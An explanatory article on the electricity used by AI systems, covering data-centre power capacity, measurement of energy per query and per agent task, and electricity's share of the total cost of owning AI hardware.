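# The energy cost of running AI and whether it limits deployment

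## What it would mean for energy to limit AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems use electricity to run specialised chips in large buildings called data centres, and to cool them. The amount they use is growing quickly, and people who study the field disagree about whether this limits AI. Some hold that energy costs so little, relative to the wealth of the organisations building advanced AI, that a developer can build and run even a very wasteful system. Others hold that the supply of power limits how many large models can be put to work, and how soon. The two groups are largely answering different questions, the first about whether developers can afford the electricity and the second about how much is available and when.

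### Units, and what the electricity does

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, so a 1,000-watt heater that runs for three hours uses 3,000 watt-hours. For data centres, the convenient units of power are the megawatt (a million watts) and the gigawatt, or GW (a billion watts), with yearly consumption in terawatt-hours, or TWh (trillions of watt-hours). A year has 8,760 hours, so a data centre drawing a constant 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year. The average American household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), an average of 1.2 kilowatts, so a gigawatt could supply about 830,000 homes.

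AI uses electricity for training and inference. In training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions are good. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A language model handles text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. It writes its answer one token at a time, with a new round of calculation for each, so longer answers and longer reasoning before the answer take more energy.

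Ostrovsky estimates that a recent training run for a leading model took around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and that a chatbot reply takes about 10<sup>14</sup>. One such run uses as much computation as about a trillion replies, or a thousand for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users. But training a model ends, while inference grows with each added user and automated task, so a limit on how many models can run at once is mostly a limit on inference.

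Inference probably takes the larger share already. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assumed that training took about 35% of the power of American AI servers in 2024 and would take roughly 20% by 2030. Leading developers train far more than most owners of AI servers do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its computing about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the computing behind AI.)

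Both kinds of work run mainly on accelerators, chips built for AI calculations. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another type. Accelerators use less than half of the electricity in many AI data centres. *GPUs account for about 40% of power usage in AI data centers* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates a data centre's total power by multiplying the power of its GPUs by three factors, based largely on specifications for one generation of Nvidia equipment. The factors are 1.53 for the rest of each server, 1.14 for computing equipment outside the servers, and 1.4 for the building. Together they make total power 2.44 times GPU power.

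| Where the power goes at full load | Watts for every 1,000 W of GPU | Share of total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,000 | 41% |
| Rest of the server: ordinary processors, storage, internal links | 530 | 22% |
| Network switches and management machines | 214 | 9% |
| Cooling, electrical losses, lighting | 698 | 29% |

The factor of 1.4 is a power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. With no overhead, the PUE would be 1. Published values vary considerably, partly because some describe the peak and others the average. Epoch AI's 1.4 applies at full load, whereas Smith and colleagues modelled a 2024 average of 1.145 for American facilities serving AI. Using 1.145 instead of 1.4 raises the GPUs' share in the table to about half. PUE also varies by operator. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by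 power capacity, 2026* uses a default peak PUE of about 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

### How much power AI uses now

Estimates of AI's electricity use give either capacity, the most power the equipment could draw, or consumption over a year, and the two are easily confused. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. They also assume that training servers work at 80% of their full capability on average, and inference servers at only about 20% by 2030, because operators must buy enough machines for the busiest hour. If a server working at full capability draws its full rated power, training servers average 84% of rated power and inference servers 36%. The utilisation figures are uncertain because they come from conversations with people in the industry, and there are few measurements to check them against.

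In an analysis of chip sales published in January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that worldwide AI capacity was about 30 GW at the end of 2025. It multiplied the number of chips the five largest makers had sold by each chip's maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to account for everything around the chips. For comparison, electricity demand in the Netherlands peaks at 19 GW.

A constant draw of 30 GW would use 263 TWh in a year. Actual AI consumption in 2025 must have been well below that, since AI chips sit idle part of the time and many of them arrived late in the year. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), reports that data centres of every kind, including those that store files and serve ordinary websites, used 485 TWh in 2025. That is an average draw of 55 GW, and about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh of electricity the world used that year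 (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, 2026).

The 30 GW figure is now nearly a year old. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the hardware's energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. Together, these rates imply that the power new chips need grows about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 divided by 1.4), which would take the world total past 50 GW by the end of 2026. This rough extrapolation assumes that buyers find electricity for every chip, which is part of what is in dispute.

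Ostrovsky estimates that AI used "only a few percent" of US electricity in mid-2026, compared with 12% for air conditioning and 8% for lighting. US data centres of all kinds used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total, and would use about 300 TWh in 2026 at the growth rates Smith and colleagues model for the following two years.

The worry is more about growth and concentration than about the national share. The IEA reports that electricity consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, while consumption by all data centres rose 17%. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, going from 0.2 GW to 1.9 GW over the two years. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single AI site in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW of capacity for computing equipment alone. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.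 A country with plenty of electricity overall can still struggle to deliver that much to one new site.

### The two claims

Energy may be too cheap to stop anyone from running AI. Ostrovsky reasons that it costs little next to hardware, so operators who are prepared to pay for the chips will probably manage to pay for the power. A rich enough buyer can also afford to use energy inefficiently. In *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know*, the engineer Jacob Cannell (2022) pictured 1,000 GPUs running 1,000 copies of a brain-sized model on about a megawatt, or 1 kilowatt a copy. Cannell thought that being a hundred times less efficient than the brain would not matter much, because a human worker costs ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much as the equivalent raw energy.

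This argument would fail if the gap were large enough. A machine that needed a billion times the brain's 20 watts would draw 20 GW, two-thirds of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, and few buyers could run even one. Cannell's hundredfold gap is ten million times smaller.

The opposing claim is that energy limits how many copies of a model can run and how soon. One copy at 1 kilowatt uses less power than an American household, but a hundred million copies would need 100 GW. That is more than three times the capacity of late 2025, and no buyer could get that much built and connected in a few months at any price. When the supply of power is fixed, inefficiency in one model also leaves less power for others, a loss that the electricity bill doesn't include. Halving the energy per task would double the number of tasks that the same supply could support.

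*The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, takes this view: "Power is now the significant binding constraint on AI progress." Morales (2026), *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, a news report on the IEA's latest findings, largely agrees, naming power grids rather than chips as the real bottleneck. The IEA's own account from earlier in 2026 describes developers scrambling for electricity and grid connections, but also for chips, factory capacity and capital. It expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last at least until the end of 2027, and more power does not help an operator who cannot get that memory.

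### How a cheap input can set the limit

An input can be a binding constraint even when its price is low. Suppose a bakery's oven can bake 1,000 loaves a day. Each loaf sells for $4.00 and requires one portion of yeast, which costs 2 cents, plus $1.50 of other inputs. The only yeast supplier in town can deliver 800 portions a day, so the bakery makes 800 loaves and the oven is idle a fifth of the time.

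If a bakery has spare oven capacity but too little yeast, the yeast delivery limits its output, even though yeast is little more than 1% of the cost of a loaf. Yeast, not the oven, is the binding constraint, because a little more of it would raise production.

One more portion of yeast would let the bakery sell one more loaf, so it is worth $2.50 to the baker, 125 times its market price. Economists call this $2.50 the shadow price of the yeast, meaning what one more unit of a scarce input is worth to its user. If the market price of yeast doubled, the bakery would lose $16 a day. If the supplier found the missing 200 portions, the bakery would gain $496 a day. After that, the oven would limit how many loaves the bakery could make, and more yeast would be worth nothing to it.

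A recipe that used a fifth less yeast per loaf would make 1,000 loaves from the same delivery. The yeast bill would stay at $16, and profit would rise by $500. For the same reason, an operator whose data centre is short of power may care a great deal about how many tokens it gets from each unit of energy, even if the electricity bill barely matters to it.

Real data centres have a similar gap between price and worth. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, doubling the price of electricity would cost an American facility less than a one-year delay would. So an operator facing a long wait for power has good reason to pay well above the usual rate to shorten it. The comparison does not prove that power causes delays, since a late delivery of chips would cost just as much. Unlike the baker, operators can also build their own generators or move to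 a place with spare supply. A high shadow price encourages them to do both, so a shortage of power may not last.

### Price, timing and physics

"Does energy limit AI?" runs together three questions.

One way energy could limit AI is if electricity made up a large share of the cost of computing. Expensive power would then make some uses of AI unprofitable, and an inefficient system might never earn enough to cover its costs. The accounts of the people who pay for data centres indicate that the share is small.

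Another question is whether enough power can reach the chips in time. This depends on power stations, transformers, permits and queues for grid connections, and the answer varies by place and year. A small electricity bill doesn't mean enough power will be available in time, as the yeast example shows.

The last question is whether physics limits how efficient computers can become. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy at any given temperature, known as the Landauer limit, so ordinary computers cannot keep becoming more efficient forever. This matters over decades, but has almost no bearing on whether a data centre gets a grid connection next year. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, hardware would take about twenty years to become a thousand times more efficient. Whether physics allows that much improvement affects what very advanced AI could eventually do with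 a given supply of energy.

The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. Someone can consistently think that electricity is a minor expense, that there is too little of it where developers want to build this year, and that chips still use far more energy than the physical minimum. In much of the argument over energy and AI, one person asks about timing and another answers about price.

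## Measuring the energy used by a query or a task

Dividing the power of the machines that produce an AI reply by the number of tokens they generate each second gives an estimate of the energy used per token. A watt is one joule per second, so the result is in joules per token, and 3,600 joules make a watt-hour (Wh). A server that draws 10,000 watts and generates 5,000 tokens a second uses 2 joules per token, or about 0.56 Wh for a reply of 1,000 tokens.

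Published estimates of the energy used by similar queries differ about tenfold, even though the calculation is simple. Some of the gap comes from disagreement about which equipment to count, and some comes from throughput, which can vary fortyfold on the same machine with prompt length.

### Choosing what to count

The narrowest measurements count only the energy accelerators use while they are working. Broader ones add the rest of the server, idle machines kept ready for traffic, and the cooling and electrical losses included in PUE. The broadest also add a share of the energy used to develop the model.

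In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google used power readings from the company's own machines to measure the energy used by prompts to its Gemini assistant. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh, counting accelerators, host processors and memory, idle machines and building overhead, or 0.10 Wh with the narrower boundary common in earlier studies. Both figures leave out training, the networks outside Google's data centres and the user's own device.

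In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh. This figure is harder to use than Google's because, as Elsworth and colleagues point out, Altman did not explain the method or the boundary of the measurement. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it includes idle machines or cooling. Both companies' figures are also well over a year old and mostly of historical interest, since Google's energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in the year before it published.

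Ostrovsky's more recent estimate is about 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message in July 2026, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. The estimate is more than double Google's figure, but it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the difference doesn't show that chatbots have become less efficient.

Once the boundary is set, the analyst needs to know how much power the equipment actually draws. The manufacturer's maximum rating gives only an upper limit, and multiplying running time by a typical power can also be inaccurate. *TokenJoule* (2026), which presents a method for predicting the energy use of language models, argues that no single average power converts running time into energy, because the draw depends on what the chips are doing. Direct readings are better, but for the leading closed models usually only the company can get them.

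### Prefill, decode and batching

A language model produces a reply in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the prompt together and store intermediate results for each one in the key-value (KV) cache, so that they don't have to reprocess the prompt for every new token. In the second, called decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, and for each one they must fetch the KV cache and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory. The chips' calculating circuits are therefore busy during prefill but mostly wait for data during decode.

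Fetching the weights takes about as long for one user as for several hundred. Operators therefore use batching, handling many users' requests together so that each fetch serves all of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the timing for a GB200 rack, an Nvidia system with 72 GPUs, running an open model called Kimi K2.6. In its example, each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000.

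The model has a trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes at four bits each. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so fetching them all takes 0.87 milliseconds. Writing 1,000 tokens means doing this 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds however many users share the batch. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds for fetching their own KV cache. Calculation takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user, of which 1 millisecond is prefill. The rack can calculate for some requests while it fetches data for others, so the slower of the two activities sets the time for a batch of *B* users:

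- fetching data: 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds
- calculating: 1.5*B* milliseconds

With 100 users, fetching takes 919 milliseconds and the rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, both times are 1.3 seconds and the rack generates about 667,000 tokens a second. Adding users beyond that point only makes everyone wait longer.

Real systems fall short of this. Epoch AI compared a fuller version of its model with 111 test runs of a closely related AI model, Kimi K2.5. The fit was best with the chips at 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, which lowered the estimate for a rack to about 400,000 tokens a second. That figure is partly an extrapolation, because the fastest test runs used systems much smaller than a full rack.

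Long prompts increase the energy used to generate a reply in two ways. Prefill must process more tokens, and the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones grows with the square of the prompt's length. Each user's KV cache also grows, so every decode step fetches more data and fewer users fit in memory together. In Epoch AI's example, prompts of 25,000 tokens reduce the useful batch size from 869 users to 130.

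Researchers disagree about how much of the energy prefill uses. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found its share negligible, with total energy rising almost in proportion to the number of output tokens. But in *TokenPowerBench*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) labelled every power reading as prefill or decode and varied the prompt length, using servers with Nvidia H100 GPUs, which predate the GB200. For Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, energy per token roughly tripled as prompts grew from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. In Epoch AI's example, too, prefill takes two-thirds of the calculating time. Leaving the prompt out of an energy estimate is probably safe for short chats with long answers, but it is a bad idea for coding agents, which send the model large amounts of existing code.

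Long reasoning uses a lot of energy because the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and the decode tokens in those steps take up space in the KV cache. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured this on one Nvidia B200 GPU with Qwen 3 32B, which can work with or without reasoning. Ordinary chat answers averaged 627 tokens and used 95 joules. Reasoned answers to graduate-level science questions averaged 7,035 tokens and used 2,192 joules, or 0.61 Wh.

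The science questions, answered with reasoning on, used 11 times as many tokens as the chats and 23 times the energy. The longer answers filled the GPU's memory, so it could handle only 128 requests at once instead of 512, and the energy per token doubled. The science questions were also harder than the chats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching reasoning on.

### A worked example

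To convert the throughput of 400,000 tokens a second into energy per token, we assume that the GB200 rack accounts for 150 kW, including its share of cooling and electrical losses. That would be consistent with a rack drawing 125 kW in a building with a PUE of 1.2. The results are proportional to this assumed power, so a true figure of 200 kW would raise all of them by a third.

Dividing 150,000 watts by 400,000 tokens a second gives 0.375 joules a token. A 1,000-token reply then takes 375 joules, or about 0.10 Wh, including the energy used to process the 8,000-token prompt.

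For longer prompts, Epoch AI gives the combined output of all the world's racks of the GB200 and its successor, the GB300. This output falls from 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts to 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. The energy figures below assume that a single GB200 rack slows down in the same proportion.

| Tokens in and out | Output tokens per second, one rack | Joules per output token | Energy per reply |
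|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 400,000 | 0.375 | 0.10 Wh |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 120,000 | 1.25 | 0.35 Wh |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 10,000 | 15 | 4.2 Wh |

The user receives an answer of the same length in every row, and the last one takes forty times the energy of the first.

The lowest energy Chung and colleagues measured for Qwen 3 235B, a smaller model than Kimi K2.6, was about 0.4 joules a token, on four B200 GPUs. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the first row of the table, because it covers only the GPUs and long reasoned answers to short questions, but it suggests that the row is roughly the right size.

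The same method can estimate the energy a coding agent uses in a heavy day's work. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple allows some software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At 1,000 output tokens per request, that is 25,000 requests. If each request also has 25,000 input tokens, it uses 0.35 Wh, so the day's work uses about 9 kWh, nearly a third of what an average American household uses in a day.

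That figure assumes an engineer spends the whole allowance, which few may do. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees averaged about a million output tokens each a day, which would take 0.35 kWh on the same assumptions. Generating 25 million output tokens in a day with 128,000-token prompts would take about 104 kWh.

All these figures are optimistic because they assume that the rack is always full and its requests are well batched. The leading closed models may also be larger than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses from prices that GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model in the spring of 2026, was significantly larger.

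However, 9 kWh could be too high for a well-run service, even if the figure for the rack's power is right. The calculation assumes that the server processes the whole prompt from scratch for each request. An agent usually resends the same conversation with a little added at the end, and a server that has kept the earlier KV cache can skip most of the prefill.

### Energy per correct answer

Wrong answers use energy too, so it makes sense to divide the total energy by the number of right answers. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) did this for 86 models whose weights anyone can download. Yang and Armour ran seven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on six kinds of hardware, from a desktop graphics card to a server with eight H100 GPUs. They kept a constant backlog of requests so that the batches stayed full, measured power with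 sensors on the GPUs, and discarded the readings from the start and end of each run.

The AIME benchmark consists of competition mathematics problems for school pupils. Twenty-nine combinations of model and settings scored at least 80% on it, and their GPU energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 Wh to 50 Wh. The lowest figure came from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort on a single workstation GPU. The highest came from GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on the eight-GPU server, so the 33-fold range reflects differences in hardware as well as models.

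These figures include only the energy used by the GPUs. Yang and Armour note that Google's total serving energy was about 1.7 times that of its active accelerators. If the same ratio held here, the range would be about 2.6 to 85 Wh.

The study also compared 44 pairs in which the same model ran on the same hardware with reasoning switched on and off. Switching it on multiplied the energy used by 3.7 on average. The score rose by a median of 4.5 points out of 100, but it fell in eight of the 44 pairs, partly because some models hit the limit on output length before finishing. On every class of hardware, a model without reasoning came within five points of the best score using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy. The last five points are presumably worth the extra energy for a hard mathematics problem but not for sorting emails.

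Within a single long answer, later tokens take more energy to generate than earlier ones. When Yang and Armour let four reasoning models write up to 128,000 tokens, energy per token rose two- to fivefold between the first 8,000 tokens and the last. By then the KV caches had grown so large that far fewer requests fitted in memory at once, while the GPUs still drew most of their earlier power.

### Typical and average queries

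A typical query can use little energy even when the service as a whole uses a lot, because a small number of requests account for most of it. Garland and Heneghan (2026) modelled this in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*. Their model calculates energy from the number of tokens, the likely design of leading language models and the specifications of servers with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, then adds building overhead and a further 31% for network equipment, uneven demand and spare machines.

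These are estimates, not measurements, and Garland and Heneghan had to guess at the designs of closed models. They tested the method by predicting the throughput of 13 public benchmark runs that they had not used to tune it, and 12 of the predictions were within a factor of two.

| Type of request | Median (Wh) | Mean (Wh) | 95% of requests use less than (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
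| Long document | 0.17 | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| Code completion | 0.21 | 0.46 | 1.70 |
| Answer based on retrieved documents | 0.46 | 0.86 | 2.75 |
| Reasoning | 0.85 | 1.60 | 5.30 |
| Deep problem solving | 2.42 | 5.46 | 20.45 |
| All requests | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.78 |

The overall median of 0.30 Wh is close to the company disclosures and to the median of 0.31 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025). Garland and Heneghan did not tune their model to any of these numbers, so the agreement is some evidence that a typical query uses about a third of a watt-hour.

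The mean, however, is 2.7 times the median, and the tenth of requests that use the most energy account for 58% of the electricity. Estimating a total therefore requires the mean. A hundred requests drawn from this mixture would use about 80 Wh, but multiplying the median by a hundred gives only 30 Wh. Garland and Heneghan chose the mixture themselves to illustrate the point, so the figures for each type of request are more reliable than the bottom row.

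### Tasks done by agents

An agent calls the model many times during a task, and it may still fail. *AgentStop* (2026) tested a small coding agent built for consumer devices on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A task could take 50 to 60 model calls. A failed attempt used about 3.0 Wh, compared with 0.35 Wh for a failed attempt at answering a question by searching the web. The agent fixed only 18.8% of the bugs, which means it failed more than four times for every success, so failed attempts added about 13 Wh to the energy used per bug fixed.

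*Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs* (Abkin, Flesher and colleagues, 2026) divides the total energy used by a group of attempts, including failures, by the number of tasks that pass an independent check. The paper uses this measure to study quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the chips have less data to move.

Quantization usually reduces the energy used per token or per test run. Yang and Armour found that 8-bit weights used about a quarter less GPU energy than 16-bit weights, with no measurable loss of score. Niu and colleagues found a saving of roughly 30% for a model with 405 billion weights. But the saving depends on batching. Chung and colleagues found that in small batches of 8 to 16 requests, the 8-bit versions they tested used more energy than the 16-bit ones in all seven comparisons.

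Abkin and colleagues tested 4-bit weights by having agents work on 16 data-analysis and software-repair tasks, with several agents sharing one GPU. They first replayed identical recorded model calls, and the 4-bit version used 10 to 25% less energy than the 8-bit one. Then they let four agents at a time work freely. With enough memory for all of them, the 4-bit version used 49% more energy per completed task, because its agents did extra work and finished fewer tasks. When memory was short, the 4-bit version used less energy per task, because its smaller weights left more room for the agents' KV caches. The models were fairly small, with 9 and 24 billion weights, so the 49% may not carry over to larger ones, but the results show that a model can use less energy per call and still use more per completed task.

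Adding agents to a task also tends to raise its energy use. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared several arrangements across 15 combinations of software task and hardware, and the one with multiple agents never used the least energy. But it was the most accurate on one task, finding security flaws.

### Common errors

The most damaging mistake is to estimate an agent's energy use by multiplying a chatbot's energy per prompt by the number of prompts a person types. Suppose the engineer with 25 million output tokens typed 100 instructions that day. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, those would use 24 Wh. The agent's 25,000 model calls took about 9 kWh, more than 300 times as much. That gap is plausible given the findings of Bai and colleagues, summarised in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), that agents use roughly a thousand times as many tokens per task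 as ordinary chat, and up to 30 times more on one run of a task than on another.

Garland and Heneghan estimated the size of this error for a university with 20,000 students. In their scenario for present use, people type 17.2 million prompts a year. At the median energy per request, these would use 5 MWh, but the full model gives 17 MWh. In a 2030 scenario with many more agents, the median-based calculation gives 19 MWh and the full model gives 287 MWh, fifteen times as much. Using the mean instead of the median and counting every model call gives only 39% of the 2030 total, because agents' calls have longer prompts than the average request.

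Token counts are easy to get because providers already report them for billing, but they are only a rough guide to energy use. Yang and Armour found that ranking models by tokens generated put 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy. Two of Google's Gemma models generated almost the same number of tokens on the same GPU, but one used 23 times the energy of the other. Energy per token can also mislead, because a model that generates twice as many tokens to do the same job may use less energy per token but more energy for the job.

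People also forget about idle machines. A GPU draws some power whether or not it has work, so a half-empty server uses more energy per token. Chung and colleagues found that fuller batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. When Yang and Armour ran one request at a time on the eight-GPU server, throughput fell elevenfold but power fell by only a third, so each token used 6.6 times as much energy on average. A benchmark that sends single requests will therefore overstate the energy per token of a busy commercial service, and a calculation that assumes full batches will understate it.

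Smith and colleagues assume that inference servers in 2030 will produce a fifth of their full output while drawing 36% of their rated power. Each unit of work would then take 1.8 times the energy it takes on a fully loaded server. Applying this rough correction to the worked example raises the short reply from 0.10 to about 0.19 Wh, not far below Google's measured 0.24 Wh, and the agent's day from 9 to about 16 kWh.

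## Electricity's share of the cost of computing

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the 9 kWh that a coding agent uses in a heavy day's work costs 90 cents. The tokens it produces that day sell for about $300. Electricity is a small part of that price, but its share of the cost of computing also depends on the other costs of running a data centre.

### Total cost of ownership

A data centre's total cost of ownership is its yearly cost, counting hardware wear, buildings, financing, electricity and upkeep. For each kilowatt of computing equipment it comes to

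*aH* + *bB* + *M* + (*p* × 8,760 × *L* × PUE)

*H* is the price of the servers and network, and *B* is the price of the building with its electrical and cooling systems. Each year the owner has to recover a fraction *a* of *H* and a fraction *b* of *B*. *M* is upkeep, including repairs, staff and taxes. The last term is the electricity bill, which is the price per kWh (*p*) multiplied by the hours in a year, the average load (*L*, the fraction of its rated power that the equipment draws) and the PUE. If the kilowatt refers to the power of the whole site, it already includes cooling, so the PUE is left out.

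The simplest value for *a* is one divided by the hardware's life in years, so a server that lasts five years costs 20% of its price each year. This ignores the cost of the money tied up in it. With an interest rate *r* and a life of *n* years, the fraction becomes *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>), which accountants call the capital recovery factor. At 7% interest, the same server costs 24% of its price each year.

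At 10 cents per kWh, a constant load of one kilowatt costs $876 a year. For a site drawing a constant gigawatt, each extra cent per kWh adds about $88 million a year.

### A gigawatt of Vera Rubin

In 2026 Young Liu, the chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, said that a 1 GW data centre built around Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to the GB200 generation, would cost up to $47 billion to build and use $1.3 billion of electricity a year (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). He put hardware depreciation at six times the power bill.

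These numbers probably come from the brokerage Bernstein, whose research note *AI Value Chain* (Rasgon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same totals and the same count of 3,557 server racks. Each rack draws 220 kW. The note assumes that racks use 78% of the site's power, so each one requires about 281 kW of site power and a gigawatt supports 3,557 of them. At $9.1 million each, the racks cost $32 billion. Land, buildings, and electrical and cooling equipment add $15 billion.

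Spreading $47 billion evenly over six years gives $7.9 billion a year in depreciation. (The note's summary has $7.2 billion, which doesn't match its inputs.) A constant gigawatt at 15 cents per kWh costs $1.31 billion a year, or about 14% of depreciation and electricity combined. Rasgon and colleagues call 15 cents an elevated price. At 8 cents, which is closer to what American industry pays, electricity costs $0.70 billion and its share falls to about 8%. The price would have to reach about 90 cents per kWh for electricity to cost as much as depreciation.

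The rack price is the least certain input. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* notes that Morgan Stanley had estimated about $7.8 million, and attributes the difference to Bernstein's forecast that fast memory will roughly triple in price by 2027. With electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the lower rack price would raise electricity's share only from 14% to 16%.

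Two of the simplifications nearly cancel out. Assuming full power all year overstates electricity use, because sites rarely draw that much. Epoch AI puts the typical average at 60 to 80% of capacity. Writing everything off in six years overstates depreciation, because buildings outlast servers. With an average draw of 70% and 15 years for the buildings and their equipment, electricity's share is about 13% at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and 7% at 8 cents.

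### Epoch AI's cost model

Epoch AI's more complete model adds financing, maintenance, staff, land, taxes and water. It describes a typical American site with 1 GW of GB200 racks, owned by a very large cloud company. The total cost of ownership is $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion a year for the site. An earlier version of the model, for a smaller site with older H100 servers, gave $10.8 million per megawatt.

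For electricity, Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kWh, an average load of 71% and a PUE of 1.14. The price is an average of state industrial rates, weighted by where developers are building data centres. These inputs give a bill of

1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 × $0.0834 = $591 million

or 7% of the total.

The total yearly cost depends more on how long the servers are assumed to last than on any plausible change in the electricity price. If they last three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion and electricity's share falls to 4.5%. If they last seven years, the cost is about $7 billion and the share is 8.4%. Doubling the electricity price would add only $0.6 billion.

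The model assumes that all power comes from the grid, and it doesn't describe an actual site. Its results are close to the Bernstein figures at a similar electricity price, though the two analyses use different chips and treat financing differently.

### From 90 cents of electricity to a $300 price

At Epoch AI's total of $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, the coding agent's day of work costs an estimated $7, including electricity. With 25,000-token prompts, the GB200 rack in the earlier example writes about 120,000 tokens a second, so it finishes the day's 25 million tokens in about three and a half minutes. The rack has 125 kW of computing equipment, so it costs about $1.06 million a year, or 3.4 cents a second.

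That assumes customers keep the rack completely busy. If servers produce only a fifth of their full output, as Smith and colleagues assume for inference in 2030, the cost of each token includes five times as much rack time. The electricity cost rises only to about $1.60, but the total cost rises to about $35.

The developer also has to pay for research. OpenAI split its computing evenly between inference and research in 2025. At that ratio, a developer would have to recover as much again for research, bringing the total to $70. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs, which produce the models customers use, made up less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments and abandoned models.

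| What the price has to cover | Running total for the day |
|---|---|
| Electricity, rack fully busy | $0.90 |
| All data-centre costs, rack fully busy | $7 |
| The same, at a fifth of full output | $35 |
| An equal amount of computing for research | $70 |
| Price charged | $300 |

The remaining $230 covers salaries, other business costs and profit, but it also includes any error in the estimate. The rack's assumed throughput is idealised, and if the real figure were a quarter of that, computing alone would cost $280. So the table can't show how profitable the service is, but it does show that electricity makes up very little of the price, even if the assumed throughput is several times too high.

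Part of the hardware cost is the chipmaker's profit. Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's gross profit made up about 29% of all spending on a GB200 data centre, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein put total spending at $35 billion per gigawatt, so Nvidia's gross profit on a one-gigawatt site would be about $10 billion, enough to buy the site's electricity for nearly eight years at 15 cents per kWh.

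The pattern is similar for a much smaller system. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of owning an A800, an older Nvidia GPU, at a Chinese medical software company. They assumed a purchase price of 120,000 yuan, a three-year life and electricity at 1 yuan (14 cents) per kWh. Depreciation came to 64 cents an hour, electricity to 8 cents and maintenance to 6 cents. Comparable GPUs rented from cloud companies for $2.82 to $5.64 an hour. Electricity was about 11% of the cost of owning the GPU and at most 3% of the cost of renting one.

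### The largest running cost

A 2022 estimate from an online forum, often repeated in arguments about AI and energy, puts energy at under a tenth of the cost of computing. Niu and colleagues, citing a Microsoft sustainability report, write that electricity is the largest part of the ongoing operating cost of a language-model service. Both statements can be true because they give electricity's share of different totals.

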